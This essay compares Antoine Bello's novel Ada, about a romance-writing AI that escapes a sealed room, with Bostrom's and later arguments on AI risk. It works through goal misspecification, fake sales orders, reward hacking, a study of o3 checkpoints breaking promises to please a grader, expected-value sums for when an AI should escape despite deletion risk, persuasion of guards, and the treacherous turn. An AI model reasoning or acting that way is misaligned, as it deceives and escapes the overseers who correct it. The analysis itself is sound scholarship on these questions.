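# Goals, deception and escape in Antoine Bello's novel Ada, compared with the AI risk debate of its time

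## The novel and the AI risk debate of 2014 to 2016

*Ada* is a detective novel by the French-American writer Antoine Bello, which Gallimard published in Paris in 2016. It follows a missing-person case about a computer program. A Silicon Valley company built the program to write romance novels and kept it in a sealed room, from which it disappeared.

Two years before *Ada*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), which argues at length that a machine far more capable than its makers could escape their control and do catastrophic harm without malice, simply by pursuing whatever goal it had. By the time *Ada* appeared, this argument had spread from a few seminar rooms and internet forums to the newspapers. The two books start from a similar situation, in which a program escapes the people who gave it its purpose, but they develop it very differently.

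### A missing-person case

Frank Logan is a police inspector in Palo Alto, California, in the unit that traces missing people. Société de Lecture (2016), a library society in Geneva that reviewed the novel in its December bulletin, describes his ordinary work: he looks for girls who have fallen into prostitution and goes after their pimps. One morning the president of the Turing Corporation sends for him because Ada, one of the firm's "collaborators", has vanished. Ada is an extremely advanced artificial intelligence. (The company's name points to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed conversation as a test of machine intelligence. The program's presumably points to Ada Lovelace, who wrote about programming a century before there were computers.)

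In Société de Lecture's summary, the firm is alarmed because it loses the income from romances that sell by the hundred thousand and may lose its trade secrets. Danger to the public is not among its reasons, and it treats the escape as a theft of its property.

Logan does not know how to conduct such an inquiry, but Ada contacts him herself. Many of the book's ideas come up in their conversations, which cover how to write a best-seller, how machine intelligence relates to human intelligence, and what would happen to democracy if programs wrote newspaper articles and political speeches as well as novels. According to the publisher's description of the English edition, Bello's *Ada* (2018), she also jokes, recognizes emotions and wants to win a Pulitzer Prize. In the same description, Logan is so shaken by what he learns about the powers and dangers of technology that he begins to wonder whether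 anyone should find her.

Logan may have that doubt because he thinks Ada is too dangerous to return to her owners, or because he thinks she has some claim to be left alone. The blurb fits either reading. The ending would help decide between them, but neither the blurb nor Société de Lecture's review describes it. A comparison with Bostrom therefore has to rest on the novel's premise and on the dealings between Ada and Logan. This limits the comparison, because arguments about risk are largely about how things turn out.

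Gallimard reissued Bello's *Ada* in its Folio paperback series in 2018. The English version appeared as an e-book in September 2018, with Bello himself listed as the publisher, as with most of his books in English. Société de Lecture admired how he pursued his questions while skilfully handling the conventions of the crime story. Academic interest came later, from literary scholars. Anaïs Guilet centred her chapter in *Créativités artificielles* on the novel. Alexandre Gefen edited the collection, which covers AI in literature and art, in 2023.

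Moisei (2024), in *Alexandre GEFEN (dir.), Créativités artificielles*, a journal review of the collection, sums up Guilet's reading. Guilet focuses on how little a machine would often need to do to surpass people, as the plot seems to suggest machines could. She argues that real invention is rare and that a machine could just as well produce most of what people write, including political speeches, sports commentary, estate agents' advertisements, romance novels and literary criticism, her own field. She concludes that the character of Ada does more to expose the automatic side of human writing than to warn of a threat from machines. Arteau-Leclerc (2024), in *Remettre les pendules à l'heure avec Créativités artificielles*, thought hers the most interesting contribution to the volume. A book about artificial creativity was likely to draw out this side of the novel, so Guilet's conclusion does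 not show that the novel lacks a warning about machines. Her conclusion does agree closely with Bello's account of how he came to write it.

The novel's commercial premise, at least, was topical. The Ink's *Can A.I. replace "all the writers"?* reprints an eyewitness account of a 2016 meeting at Stanford's AI laboratory, next to Logan's Palo Alto, where researchers and venture capitalists discussed how to replace all writers with AI. Ten years later, Jonniaux (2026) reported in *Robert Laffont va publier un premier roman écrit à l'IA* that a major French publisher would publish a novel whose first draft was written by a machine.

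### How Bello came to write it

Bello was born in Boston in 1970, writes in French and has lived in the United States since 2002. He co-founded a company, Ubiqus, and ran it for about fifteen years. He sold it in 2007 and wrote full time for the next decade. His best-known work is the *Falsificateurs* trilogy (2007 to 2015), about a secret international organisation that fabricates events and rewrites history. The organisation's success depends on telling a story well enough that the world takes it for fact. The last volume appeared the year before *Ada*, which takes up a related idea, a machine that can produce convincing stories to order.

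Bello gave his fullest account of the novel's origin on the podcast Remarquable, apparently in early 2023, since he and the host, Thomas Gauthier, discuss ChatGPT and the French pension reform as current news. He enjoyed research, plotting and even revision, but he dreaded the writing itself. He would sit at the keyboard, knowing from a detailed synopsis what had to happen in the scene, and notice that he was working out the next sentence much as he would have programmed a computer to do it.

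Bello gives an example in which each step of writing consists of generating alternatives and discarding most of them. He begins with the opening sentence of a chapter, which ought to be strong. An heir of the American *roman noir* would start with the weather, such as clouds gathering over San Francisco. A writer in the clipped manner of the French crime novelist Jean-Patrick Manchette would have a man go out and slam the door of his Peugeot 504. Bello picks the option that suits the book and the character, then repeats the procedure for individual words. If a car is in a bad way and "rotten" strikes the wrong note, he tries a few synonyms from memory, goes to a thesaurus, and then checks whether people used the word he found in the 1970s.

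Bello recalled that he began the novel by asking what would happen when humans programmed computers to think, and finished it a year later convinced that "nous pensons comme des ordinateurs" ("we think like computers"). He then turned to free will, saying he thought it almost impossible that two people with the same brain wiring and exactly the same experiences would ever decide differently, though he hoped that the will played some small part.

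The passage is thin evidence about minds. Bello describes sorting and rejecting candidates, the part of composition he could watch, but says little about where they came from. His idea of a program is also of its time. It follows a list of rules and consults a bank of synonyms, whereas ChatGPT's makers trained it on vast quantities of text. But the passage explains a good deal about the novel. Bello came to his machine by seeing that a writer resembles one, rather than by asking what it might do to people.

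Bello does not accept all the implications of the idea that "we think like computers". In the same interview he insists that a true author always writes the same novel. The characters and the plot vary, but the obsessions return, and readers come for those. Ada, asked for a romance today and another tomorrow, will write two unrelated books. But if wiring and experience fix a person's obsessions, a machine with a suitable history might have obsessions too. Bello partly recognizes this when he imagines publishers inventing authors for a program to write as, each with a name and a past, though he says he cannot predict whether readers would accept this.

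Bello told Gauthier that he had read a lot about AI and that parts of the subject still escaped him, but he did not mention Bostrom or any other author on it. He did discuss Jorge Luis Borges, for the library that contains every possible book, and Isaac Asimov, for the science of predicting history in *Foundation* rather than for the robot stories. If the novel took a year, Bello was probably working on it in 2015, when a reader of the American press could hardly have missed the debate about AI risk. He therefore probably knew something of the debate, but this does not show that *Superintelligence* was a source for *Ada*. Common exposure to the ideas then in circulation is enough to explain the resemblances between the two books.

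### What Bostrom argued

*Superintelligence* also starts with a story. Some sparrows decide that an owl would make their lives easier and set off to find an owl egg, though one bird objects that they should first work out how to tame an owl. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, including science, strategy and persuasion. This is a much higher standard than brilliance at one trade, and Société de Lecture's phrase "extremely advanced" doesn't show that Ada meets it.

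Bostrom argues that human intelligence is not an upper limit, so researchers may one day build a machine that equals people at general reasoning, and therefore at designing machines. It could then improve itself, and the improved version could do so better still. The system might go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it quickly enough to give the first such system a lead that nobody could contest. The outcome would then depend on the system's goals. Bostrom holds that a very capable system could have almost any final goal, so high intelligence does not guarantee good ones. He also holds that most goals, however harmless they look, give a system reason to stay in operation, keep its goal from being altered and acquire resources. The danger therefore begins with the objective, which is the makers' written statement of the result they build or train the system to bring about.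 If they have written it carelessly, a superintelligence could carry it out at everyone's expense and resist correction. It might behave impeccably until it was too strong to stop, so good conduct during testing would prove little. The makers would have to solve the problem of control beforehand, and might get only one attempt.

None of this was predicted for a specific date. Bostrom reported polls of researchers whose combined median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and he warned in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong.

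The book was dense, with tables and a taxonomy of failure modes, and came from an academic press, but in August 2014 it was on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books. The same month, Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on research priorities for AI. Anderson (2015), writing for BBC Culture, named Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking among the signatories. The article also cited a forecast by Ray Kurzweil, then a director of engineering at Google, that computers would outsmart the cleverest human by 2029. A French blog interested in whether a robot would ever write a novel reposted the article as *Le robot romancier* in April 2016, the year *Ada* came out.

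The letter was milder than its most famous signatures suggested, so many researchers who had no patience with talk of doom were willing to sign it. It assumed that AI would bring large benefits and called for research to make systems robust as well as capable, so that they would do what people wanted. The attached list of topics included driverless cars, unemployment and the long-term control of very capable machines.

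### The sceptics

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which became the opposition's best-known line. He did not rule out that the problem might arise some day, but he saw no path to it from the software of the time that anyone could usefully work on. He also thought talk of killer robots distracted from a nearer problem, job losses from automation.

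In a December 2014 essay, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, accused the alarmists of confusing intelligence with autonomy. He argued that a program can play superb chess without being able to decide that it would rather do something else. In September 2016, he criticized the polls in *MIT Technology Review*. He had asked the elected fellows of the main American AI society when they expected Bostrom's superintelligence, and 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5 percent expected it in ten to twenty-five years, 67.5 percent expected it later than that, and 25 percent said it would never arrive.

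Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about timing. Bostrom's argument does not depend on superintelligence being near, and a fellow who expected it in forty years could consistently want people to start preparing. This reply is enough to answer the survey and much of Ng's joke, which was also about distance, but it is a weaker answer to the point about autonomy. Bostrom would answer that point by saying that a system can get out of hand without a will of its own if it has an objective and enough skill at finding the means to it. The real disagreement of those years was over whether this is true.

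*Ada* belongs in that disagreement even if its author had never heard of it. In the novel, a program that writes romances on demand escapes. Etzioni said people had no grounds for inferring such behavior from clever software, and the novel has to make it believable. That involves two questions Bostrom had already answered in his own way. The first is where a machine's goals come from, and whether they stay as its makers wrote them or become something else. The second is how the machine will pursue its goals, and above all what it will do to people who stand in its way.

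## What Ada is built to want and what she comes to want

### A hundred thousand readers

On the podcast Remarquable, Bello said Ada's creators gave her the objective of publishing a romance novel that would reach at least 100,000 readers. A little later he gave the target as "100 000 exemplaires", or copies. The difference matters for a program, since some people buy novels without reading them and a single library copy may have fifty readers. The Turing Corporation can count copies fairly easily but can hardly count readers, so in practice Ada would have to work towards a sales figure. Société de Lecture also lists, among the things she discusses with Logan, how to write a novel that sells 100,000 copies.

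Besides the figure, the firm presumably wants a book that people enjoy enough to buy the next one, and it wants to stay out of court. Bello's sentence includes neither aim. This is called goal misspecification. The written objective differs from what the makers wanted, so a system that pursues it well produces results they did not want.

A hypothetical example, not taken from the novel, shows how this happens. Suppose Ada has three plans and can forecast the recorded sales of each. If she writes an honest book and the firm sells it in the usual way, she expects 40,000 copies. If she promotes the same book with fake reviews and manipulative messages aimed at lonely people, she expects 90,000. If she places orders in the names of customers who do not exist, she can bring recorded sales to 100,000. She chooses the fake orders because she expects only that plan to meet her objective. She does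 not have to like fraud to choose it, because the objective does not include honesty and so dishonesty does not count against a plan.

Her makers now forbid faked sales. Both remaining plans fall short of 100,000 copies on average, with a forecast of 90,000 for manipulative promotion and 40,000 for the honest book. If the objective scores plans by how close they come, manipulation wins by 50,000 copies. If only success counts, Ada has to compare the chances of passing 100,000, which she can't work out from the averages alone. A book with a forecast of 90,000 will fairly often pass 100,000, while a book with a forecast of 40,000 very rarely will. If the chances are, say, 35 percent and 2 percent, manipulation wins again. The honest book will keep losing until the makers either think of and forbid every profitable abuse or write what they value into the objective.

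Bostrom's own examples are more lurid. In one, a machine whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. In another, which Fitch recalls in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom about *Superintelligence*, smiley faces cover whole galaxies. Faking book orders involves the same error in the objective but takes only an internet connection and some money, whereas a reader could object that no machine has the powers Bostrom's examples require.

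*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues in June 2016, the year of the novel, treats the problem on a similarly small scale. Its running example is a cleaning robot. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it may close its eyes. If its makers measure its work by how much bleach it uses, it may pour bleach down the drain. The paper calls this reward hacking and lists four other problems, including damage a robot does while pursuing its goal, such as knocking over a vase on the way to the dirt. The six researchers, half of them at Google, chose problems that could be studied in existing learning systems. This partly answered Andrew Ng's complaint that nobody could yet do useful work on the subject. The paper almost certainly came too late to influence Bello.

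### Enough paperclips

Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine with an unlimited goal, and in the interview with Fitch he sums up how things might go wrong as "just endless paperclips". An obvious fix is to set a finite target, and Ada's goal of selling 100,000 books looks safer than an instruction to sell as many as possible.

*Superintelligence* considers that repair and rejects it. Suppose a machine's goal is to make at least a million paperclips, and it has made and counted them. If it reasons carefully, it still won't be completely certain that it has succeeded, because a sensor may be faulty or the count may be wrong. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the expected value of a plan equals its probability of success. To use illustrative figures, stopping now might give a probability of 0.99, while making some spares and counting again would raise it to 0.999, a gain of 0.009.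 The goal gives no weight to the steel and electricity used or the inconvenience to anyone else, so the machine has a reason to go on. It then has the same reason to go from 0.999 to 0.9999, and so on, so the goal can justify unlimited effort even though the number of paperclips it specifies is finite.

Ada likewise could not be sure she had sold 100,000 books, because shops return unsold copies and accountants correct their figures. A program designed only to maximize the probability of having reached that number would keep selling well past it, and might then try to influence the accountants.

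But a machine's makers don't have to build it this way. They could have it accept the first plan it finds with, say, a 95 percent chance of success. Or they could have it score each plan by its probability of success minus a penalty for effort. If another round of counting adds 0.02 to the penalty and only 0.009 to the probability of success, the machine stops.

Bostrom objects that the "good enough" design allows extravagant plans as well as modest ones. A plan that devotes a continent to paperclips also has a better than 95 percent chance of success, and the machine might find it first, since "do whatever makes success most likely" is a very simple plan to describe. He is more receptive to penalties, and makes an exception for goals that penalize sweeping effects on the world. The makers then have to define what they are penalizing. If they count only Ada's own computing time, she can reduce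 the penalty by getting people to do the work. If they count every change in the world, a best-seller carries a large penalty, because her job is to change what 100,000 people read.

Bostrom shows that "good enough" designs don't guarantee safety. He doesn't show that a machine with such a design would probably get out of control, and his argument is strongest against a machine that maximizes a probability with no penalty for doing so. Bello's remarks leave open whether Ada is such a machine. Either way, in the novel she does not simply keep pursuing her numerical target.

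### The Pulitzer Prize

In Gallimard's description of the paperback of Bello's novel, Ada has "d'autres ambitions" (other ambitions) and "se pique de décrocher un jour le prix Pulitzer". The verb "se pique" is slightly mocking and suggests that she rather fancies her chances. In the description of Bello's English edition, her ambitions are "bigger" and she "has her sights on" the prize. Bello published that edition himself, so he presumably approved the wording. The difference is small, but it bears on the main question about her, because "other" suggests an end that her makers did not give her, while "bigger" could describe the old one on a larger scale.

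A Pulitzer sells books, so a program in search of readers might pursue one as an instrumental goal, that is, as a means to another goal. But it is a strange way to reach 100,000 buyers of romances, because the fiction prize tends to go to literary novels, and a program that can write a romance on demand would get there sooner by writing another one. Offering Ada a choice of two manuscripts could settle whether she wants the prize for the sake of readers. The first is certain to sell 100,000 copies and win nothing, while the second will probably win the prize but sell only 30,000 copies even with it. If she wants the prize for the sake of readers, she will take the first. Neither publisher's description mentions a choice like this, but the mocking verb fits vanity better than a marketing plan, which slightly favours the view that she has come to want the prize for its own sake.

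Bostrom has an argument against that reading. He holds that a capable agent has reason to protect its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. Suppose Ada wants readers for her romances and foresees that by next month she will care about prizes instead. She can predict that she will then write slow, demanding novels that few of her readers will finish. That would be a loss by her current standard, so she should prevent the change if she can. On this account, a machine whose goals drifted from romance to literature would be either a poor planner or unable to control its own development. Bostrom argues in much the same way that an agent has reason to keep itself in operation.

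Bostrom allows exceptions, however, and one of them fits Ada well. An agent whose goals are visible to others may gain by changing them to make a better impression. Bello believes that readers come to a writer for the writer's obsessions. If he is right, a program that needs readers has a reason to acquire an obsession, and a real one might convince them better than a pretended one. The wish for a Pulitzer could then be a new final goal that Ada adopted to serve her old one. Nothing suggests that Bello had this in mind, but it means that an Ada whose goals change need not contradict Bostrom.

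The argument also has a larger gap, because it applies only to an agent that already has the goal in question. The makers write an objective and train a system until it does well by it, but the system may have learned to pursue something that merely accompanied success. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case. Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right. The objective was sound, but the program had picked up a different goal that earned the same reward. If something similar happened to Ada, the 100,000 readers were never her own goal and she had no reason to protect it. Bello, who pictured a program as a list of rules, probably didn't think of her in this way, but a present-day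 reader might find this the easiest way to explain her.

### Whether intelligence brings better goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for an Ada who wants a Pulitzer, but it implies that her cleverness is not enough to explain the wish. Many readers will feel that it is, since a clever Ada would naturally find romances beneath her and want to write something better. According to the thesis, though, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A far more capable Ada might go on writing ever more effective romances and never want a prize.

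In the interview with Fitch, Bostrom also says he distrusts the word "empathy" because it covers both understanding what other people feel and caring about it. Psychopaths, he says, often understand others' feelings well without caring about them. He expects a sufficiently advanced AI to understand people's feelings too, but thinks it would care about them only if its designers managed to build that in. According to both publishers' descriptions, Ada picks up on emotions, which a romance novelist needs to do, but this doesn't show whether she wishes her readers well.

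The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the thesis is plausible because it relies on a narrow idea of intelligence. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022) sets out the standard argument as two premises, that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. To be believable, they argue, the first premise needs general intelligence, the broad human sort, which includes the ability to question whether a goal is worth having. The second needs only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, and at least one premise is false if the meaning stays the same.

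Their objection makes the Pulitzer less surprising. An Ada with only instrumental intelligence would never ask why 100,000 readers should matter, but one general enough to outwit a company could, and she might not be satisfied with the answer. She would still have to judge the goal by some standard. If she cares only about the number of readers, she will keep the goal, and if she has other standards, they may be no better for anyone else. Müller and Cannon argue well against inferring from the orthogonality thesis that a superintelligence *would* keep a foolish goal. Their argument is weaker against the more modest claim that its makers could not count on it to arrive at a good one. They also accept that purely instrumental AI could cause very serious harm through bad design or misuse.

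Bello's later comments make Ada sound less like someone with ambitions. He said on Remarquable that when he repeated a question to ChatGPT, he was struck that the new answer might agree in substance but differed in form, as if another person had replied. This led him to contrast Ada's unrelated romances with the recurring obsessions of a true author. But ChatGPT's answers vary because the program picks each word partly at random, so the variation is poor evidence about goals. Two unrelated romances may be aimed at the same 100,000 readers. A program that changed its plots, themes and style whenever the figures required it would be more single-minded than any novelist, but its aim would be the number of readers.

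Bello had a different kind of constancy in mind. He told Gauthier that people write to find out who they are, and that readers recognize themselves in what the writer finds. The invented authors he imagined for ChatGPT, a "Derek Williams" for *noir* and a "Marie Collins" for romances, would have to fake such a self. By this standard, the Ada he described in the interview falls short, because she writes whatever the button selects. The Ada who wants a Pulitzer does somewhat better, since a wish that persists from one book to the next at least resembles an obsession.

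### Learning to please the grader

Wanting a Pulitzer means wanting a jury's approval, which is different from wanting to write well, although both may lead to the same book. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to measure a similar difference in real AI models. They studied models in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a grader, here an automated one, scores what the model does and training strengthens whatever scores well. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves exactly like one that simply does what they intend.

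To distinguish the two, the researchers changed what the models believed. They took checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. They trained each checkpoint further on invented memos, news articles and academic papers. One version learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another learned the reverse. Stating this in the prompt would not have been enough, because the model might have disbelieved it or recognized a test. The documents had to give the grader and someone else conflicting preferences, because a model told only what the grader rewards might conclude that users want the same thing and do it for their sake.

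The measure is a difference between two rates. If *f* is a type of behavior, *G* the grader and *D* the developer, then

gap = rate of *f* when *G* wants *f* and *D* does not − rate of *f* when *D* wants *f* and *G* does not.

A positive gap means the model favors what it believes the grader rewards. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not complete the task without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9 percent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40 and 24 percent, a gap of 16. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87 percent before it saw any of the documents, so the experiment produced the honesty, by persuading the model that honesty would score well.

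The models showed the same tendency in morally trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, their preference for the grader's side rose during training, while their preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please one known party, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time. It also registered a rise from 33 to 86 points in a model that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to cheat on tests. The o3 figures come from unfinished checkpoints, mostly working on code, so they are limited direct evidence about the product OpenAI released. They do show that a preference for the grader grew during ordinary training, although nobody had written it into the objective.

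This is a harder problem than Ada's faked sales, where the makers could in principle repair the objective. A model that has learned to please its grader will satisfy the repaired objective too, as long as it thinks the grader is looking. The measure does not show why a model seeks approval. The model might value approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some further goal, for instance by avoiding modification, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. Telling them apart would take a test like the choice between two manuscripts, in which approval and the further goal lead to different actions.

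## Why Ada escapes and how she deals with people

### A reason to leave

Ada could have a reason to leave the room even if she didn't want prizes. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set out the argument eight years before the novel in *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008). His example is a robot whose makers want it only to play chess. Unless they design it carefully, he argues, it will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, break into other machines to copy itself and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program it to do this, because it wins no games while it is off, wins more with more computing power, and would win none if somebody reprogrammed it to play draughts. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning only that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

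Bostrom made a more guarded claim about survival. He argued that even an agent that does not value its survival for its own sake would, in a fairly wide range of conditions, care about it to some degree because surviving would help it achieve what it does value.

Some invented numbers show how this might work for a novelist in a locked laboratory. Suppose Ada wants only to bring off one best-seller. Inside, where the firm chooses the title, the cover and the publication date, she puts her chance of success at 0.3. Outside, with the whole internet to work with, she puts it at 0.7, provided nobody stops her. Let *r* be the chance that the firm catches and deletes her before the book is out. A deleted program cannot succeed, so escape gives her a chance of 0.7(1 − *r*), and she should go if

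0.7(1 − *r*) > 0.3, that is, if *r* < 4/7, or about 0.57.

Ada leaves if *r* is 0.4, which gives her a 0.42 chance outside, but stays if *r* is 0.6, which lowers that chance to 0.28. She doesn't have to dislike the room to leave, and deletion bothers her only because she would lose the book.

This calculation depends heavily on the threat of deletion, which the Turing Corporation has little reason to carry out. It makes money from Ada, and its president has sent for a policeman whose job is to find people and bring them back. If capture merely returned her to the room and her old chance of 0.3, she would lose nothing by trying to escape, and she would gain from it unless she was certain to be caught.

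However, 0.3 is probably much too low for her chance of success inside the room. According to Société de Lecture, her romances sell by the hundred thousand, so the room is a very good place to pursue the target her makers gave her. If her chance inside is 0.95, even guaranteed success outside would justify a risk of deletion of no more than 5 percent. Her chance of winning the Pulitzer inside is much lower, because a firm that makes its money from romances would be unlikely to give her two years for a serious novel. If that chance is 1 percent inside and 5 percent outside, she should accept any risk of deletion below 80 percent, since only the ratio of the two chances matters. Omohundro's argument therefore explains the escape much better if she already wants the Pulitzer than if she is still pursuing her original target.

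### Gallow's objection

Bostrom wants a more general conclusion that covers machines whose goals nobody knows. In *Instrumental divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines whether that conclusion is justified by imagining a perfectly rational agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. Sia has no general leaning towards survival, because she is as likely to prefer a world without herself as a world with herself in it. However, Gallow finds that rationality alone would incline her to make choices that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to make choices that leave her more options later.

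If Ada's desires were random, one of these biases would favour leaving the room and another would favour staying. Suppose she can only write romances in the room, while outside she could write romances, write literary novels or give up writing. If each of these four lives is equally likely to be her favourite, the odds are three to one that she has to leave to get it. But she controls much less of what happens to her outside, so any plan she makes there is a gamble on several outcomes, some of which she would like and some of which she wouldn't. The average of such a mix is seldom the option she would like most. Gallow says he has "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a particular decision, and he concludes that the biases he found give at best weak support to Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe.

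*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes even the tendency towards stable desires, arguing that rationality about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If this is right, an Ada who drifts from romance to literature is not being irrational.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow without relying on random goals. It argues that a human power to override a system is a disadvantage to the system whatever its goal is, so nobody has to estimate how common each goal might be. It concedes, however, that a disadvantage of unknown size gives a system an incentive but does not allow anyone to predict what the system will do.

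Gallow's objection leaves the sum about Ada intact, because her goals are not random. Her makers chose a goal that takes a working program to reach. But they could have given her other goals as well. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that survival may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together, so an agent that has the one goal need not seek survival. Suppose Ada also cares about staying where her makers put her, and gives this a weight *w* on the same scale as a best-seller. She leaves only if

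0.7(1 − *r*) > 0.3 + *w*.

With *w* at 0.2, she leaves only if the risk is below about 0.29. With *w* at 0.4 or more, she stays in the room even if the door is open and nobody is watching. Omohundro allowed for this when he wrote that designers could counteract the drives. Designers would have to give a machine such a preference and be sure it was there, but a model that has only learned to please its grader would pass the same tests.

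*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the question of whether a machine would seek power from the question of how much it would seek. Its author, for example, hopes to be paid every month but finds world domination unappealing. Ada needs computers to run on, a way to send out a manuscript and perhaps a bank account. A program that maximized its chance of a Pulitzer regardless of the consequences might seek far more, but Ada's escape from a laboratory is poor evidence that she is such a program.

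### Captive, fugitive or candidate

Société de Lecture writes that Ada "s'est évadée", the ordinary French for a prisoner who has broken out, and the publisher's description of Bello's paperback has her "enfermée", or shut in. These words suggest a captive who wants her freedom. However, in the same description, the publisher moves directly from the work she was designed for to her "other ambitions", where a reader of detective stories would expect a motive, and the one it names is the Pulitzer. Recognition therefore seems the most likely reason for her escape, though neither the reviewer nor the publisher says outright why she left.

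An odd case in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* helps to separate these motives from Omohundro's. If two AIs have the same goal, the weaker may conclude that it should destroy itself and let the stronger pursue that goal. If Turing built a better Ada with the same goal and needed the old one's computers, a program that cared only about getting the romances to readers would agree to be deleted, while one that wanted freedom, or wanted the prize for itself, would refuse. The synopsis at the bookseller Blackwell's describes an Ada who has a sense of humor and gives her opinion, and it is hard to imagine her agreeing to be replaced by an improved model.

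The way Ada disappears also suggests that Bello was thinking of a person. Programs move between computers by copying. In Ada's place, Omohundro's chess robot would have sent out a copy and left the original running, so that romances kept arriving on schedule. Nobody would have called the police, and *r* would have been close to zero. Bello leaves the room empty because his plot is a missing-person case, which requires Ada to be gone.

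If Ada escaped to pursue the prize, Bostrom's argument is enough to explain it, because escaping was a means to her goal. If she wanted freedom for its own sake, she decided that she would rather do something else, which Etzioni said the existence of clever programs gave us no reason to expect.

### The sealed room

Containment means keeping a system from affecting the world except through channels its makers allow. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats it as one of several methods of control. He suggests putting a metal cage around the machine, because even without a network connection it might send radio signals by manipulating the currents in its own circuits. He is less confident about the people involved, because somebody has to read what the machine writes, and a persuasive enough machine could influence that person.

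Ada's room is airtight, but the firm has to take her manuscripts out to sell them, and each is several hundred pages of prose that a machine has designed to move its readers. Sales figures and reviews also have to come in if she is to learn what those readers like. Bostrom notes that the safest box lets nothing out, but that a machine in it is useless. By publishing what Ada writes, the firm gives up a large part of containment even if nobody makes a security mistake.

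In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to show how vulnerable the person guarding a confined AI might be to persuasion. He played the AI over text chat against volunteers who were sure that nothing could persuade them to let one out. Each volunteer had to keep talking for an agreed time but could keep refusing. Yudkowsky persuaded the first two to release him. He then played three more games for money, winning one and losing two. He never published the conversations, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the volunteers who gave in, and five games are too few to estimate how often a machine would succeed. They do show that confining a system doesn't protect the people who talk to it from persuasion, and that convincing some of them to release it did not take superhuman ability.

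Nothing in the published accounts of the novel suggests that Ada got out in this way. She speaks to Logan after her escape, and he was never her guard. Yudkowsky's volunteers had to decide whether to release an AI they still held, whereas Logan has to decide whether to recapture one that is already loose, when any harm from its release may already have begun. He can also consider how she has used her freedom so far, which is evidence a guard would not have.

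### What she tells Logan and what she hides

Ada takes a risk by contacting Logan, the detective on her case, so she should expect to gain something from it. Suppose the firm has a 20 percent chance of catching her if she keeps quiet. If she contacts Logan and fails to win him over, the chance rises to 30 percent because he learns something useful. If she wins him over, it falls to 5 percent. Contacting him then lowers her risk if she has a better than 40 percent chance of winning him over. Ada reads emotions and writes love stories, so she might well think her chances are good enough. She might also simply want someone to talk to.

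Whether Ada deceives Logan depends on what counts as deception. Lying is saying something one believes to be false so that someone else will believe it. Concealment keeps someone ignorant without a false statement. In open persuasion, the speaker gives reasons the listener can check and does not hide her aims. Ada certainly conceals things, since the firm did not foresee her escape and does not know where she is, and Logan does not know how to find her. She also seems to practise open persuasion with Logan, since she approaches him under her own name and argues about ideas. Neither the reviews nor the publishers' descriptions mention a lie.

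They do leave room for something harder to classify. Logan is a policeman who usually pursues pimps. Ada could tell him that a company kept her locked in a room, made her work and took the money. This would be true, he could check it, and nothing else she could say would be more likely to win him over. (The line is not from the novel, but both halves of the parallel are in Société de Lecture's summary.) A machine that chooses true statements for their effect on one listener does not lie to him or hide its case from him, but he might still be right to feel manipulated.

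In Bostrom's treacherous turn, a system behaves well while it is weak and acts on its real goals once nobody can stop it. Ada fits the first part of this scenario. She wrote what the firm wanted until the day she vanished, and her makers could evidently predict little of what she would do next from her good conduct in the laboratory. But she does not wait until she is beyond reach. Blackwell's synopsis says that she "appears unstoppable", yet the description of Bello's English edition ends with Logan wondering whether anyone should find her, which suggests that someone could. She also talks to the police, whereas Bostrom's machine would give no warning.

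Her earlier obedience need not have been an act, either. If she came to want a Pulitzer only late, she had been writing romances in good faith. In one version of Bostrom's "treacherous turn", the system never pretends. It grows more capable and discovers a way of reaching its goal that its makers didn't foresee and would have hated. This is closer to Ada's case than the version in which a system hides its intentions until it can act on them, although pursuing a Pulitzer would still be a strange way to fulfil the goal of writing romances.

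### Speeches, newspapers and a detective's doubt

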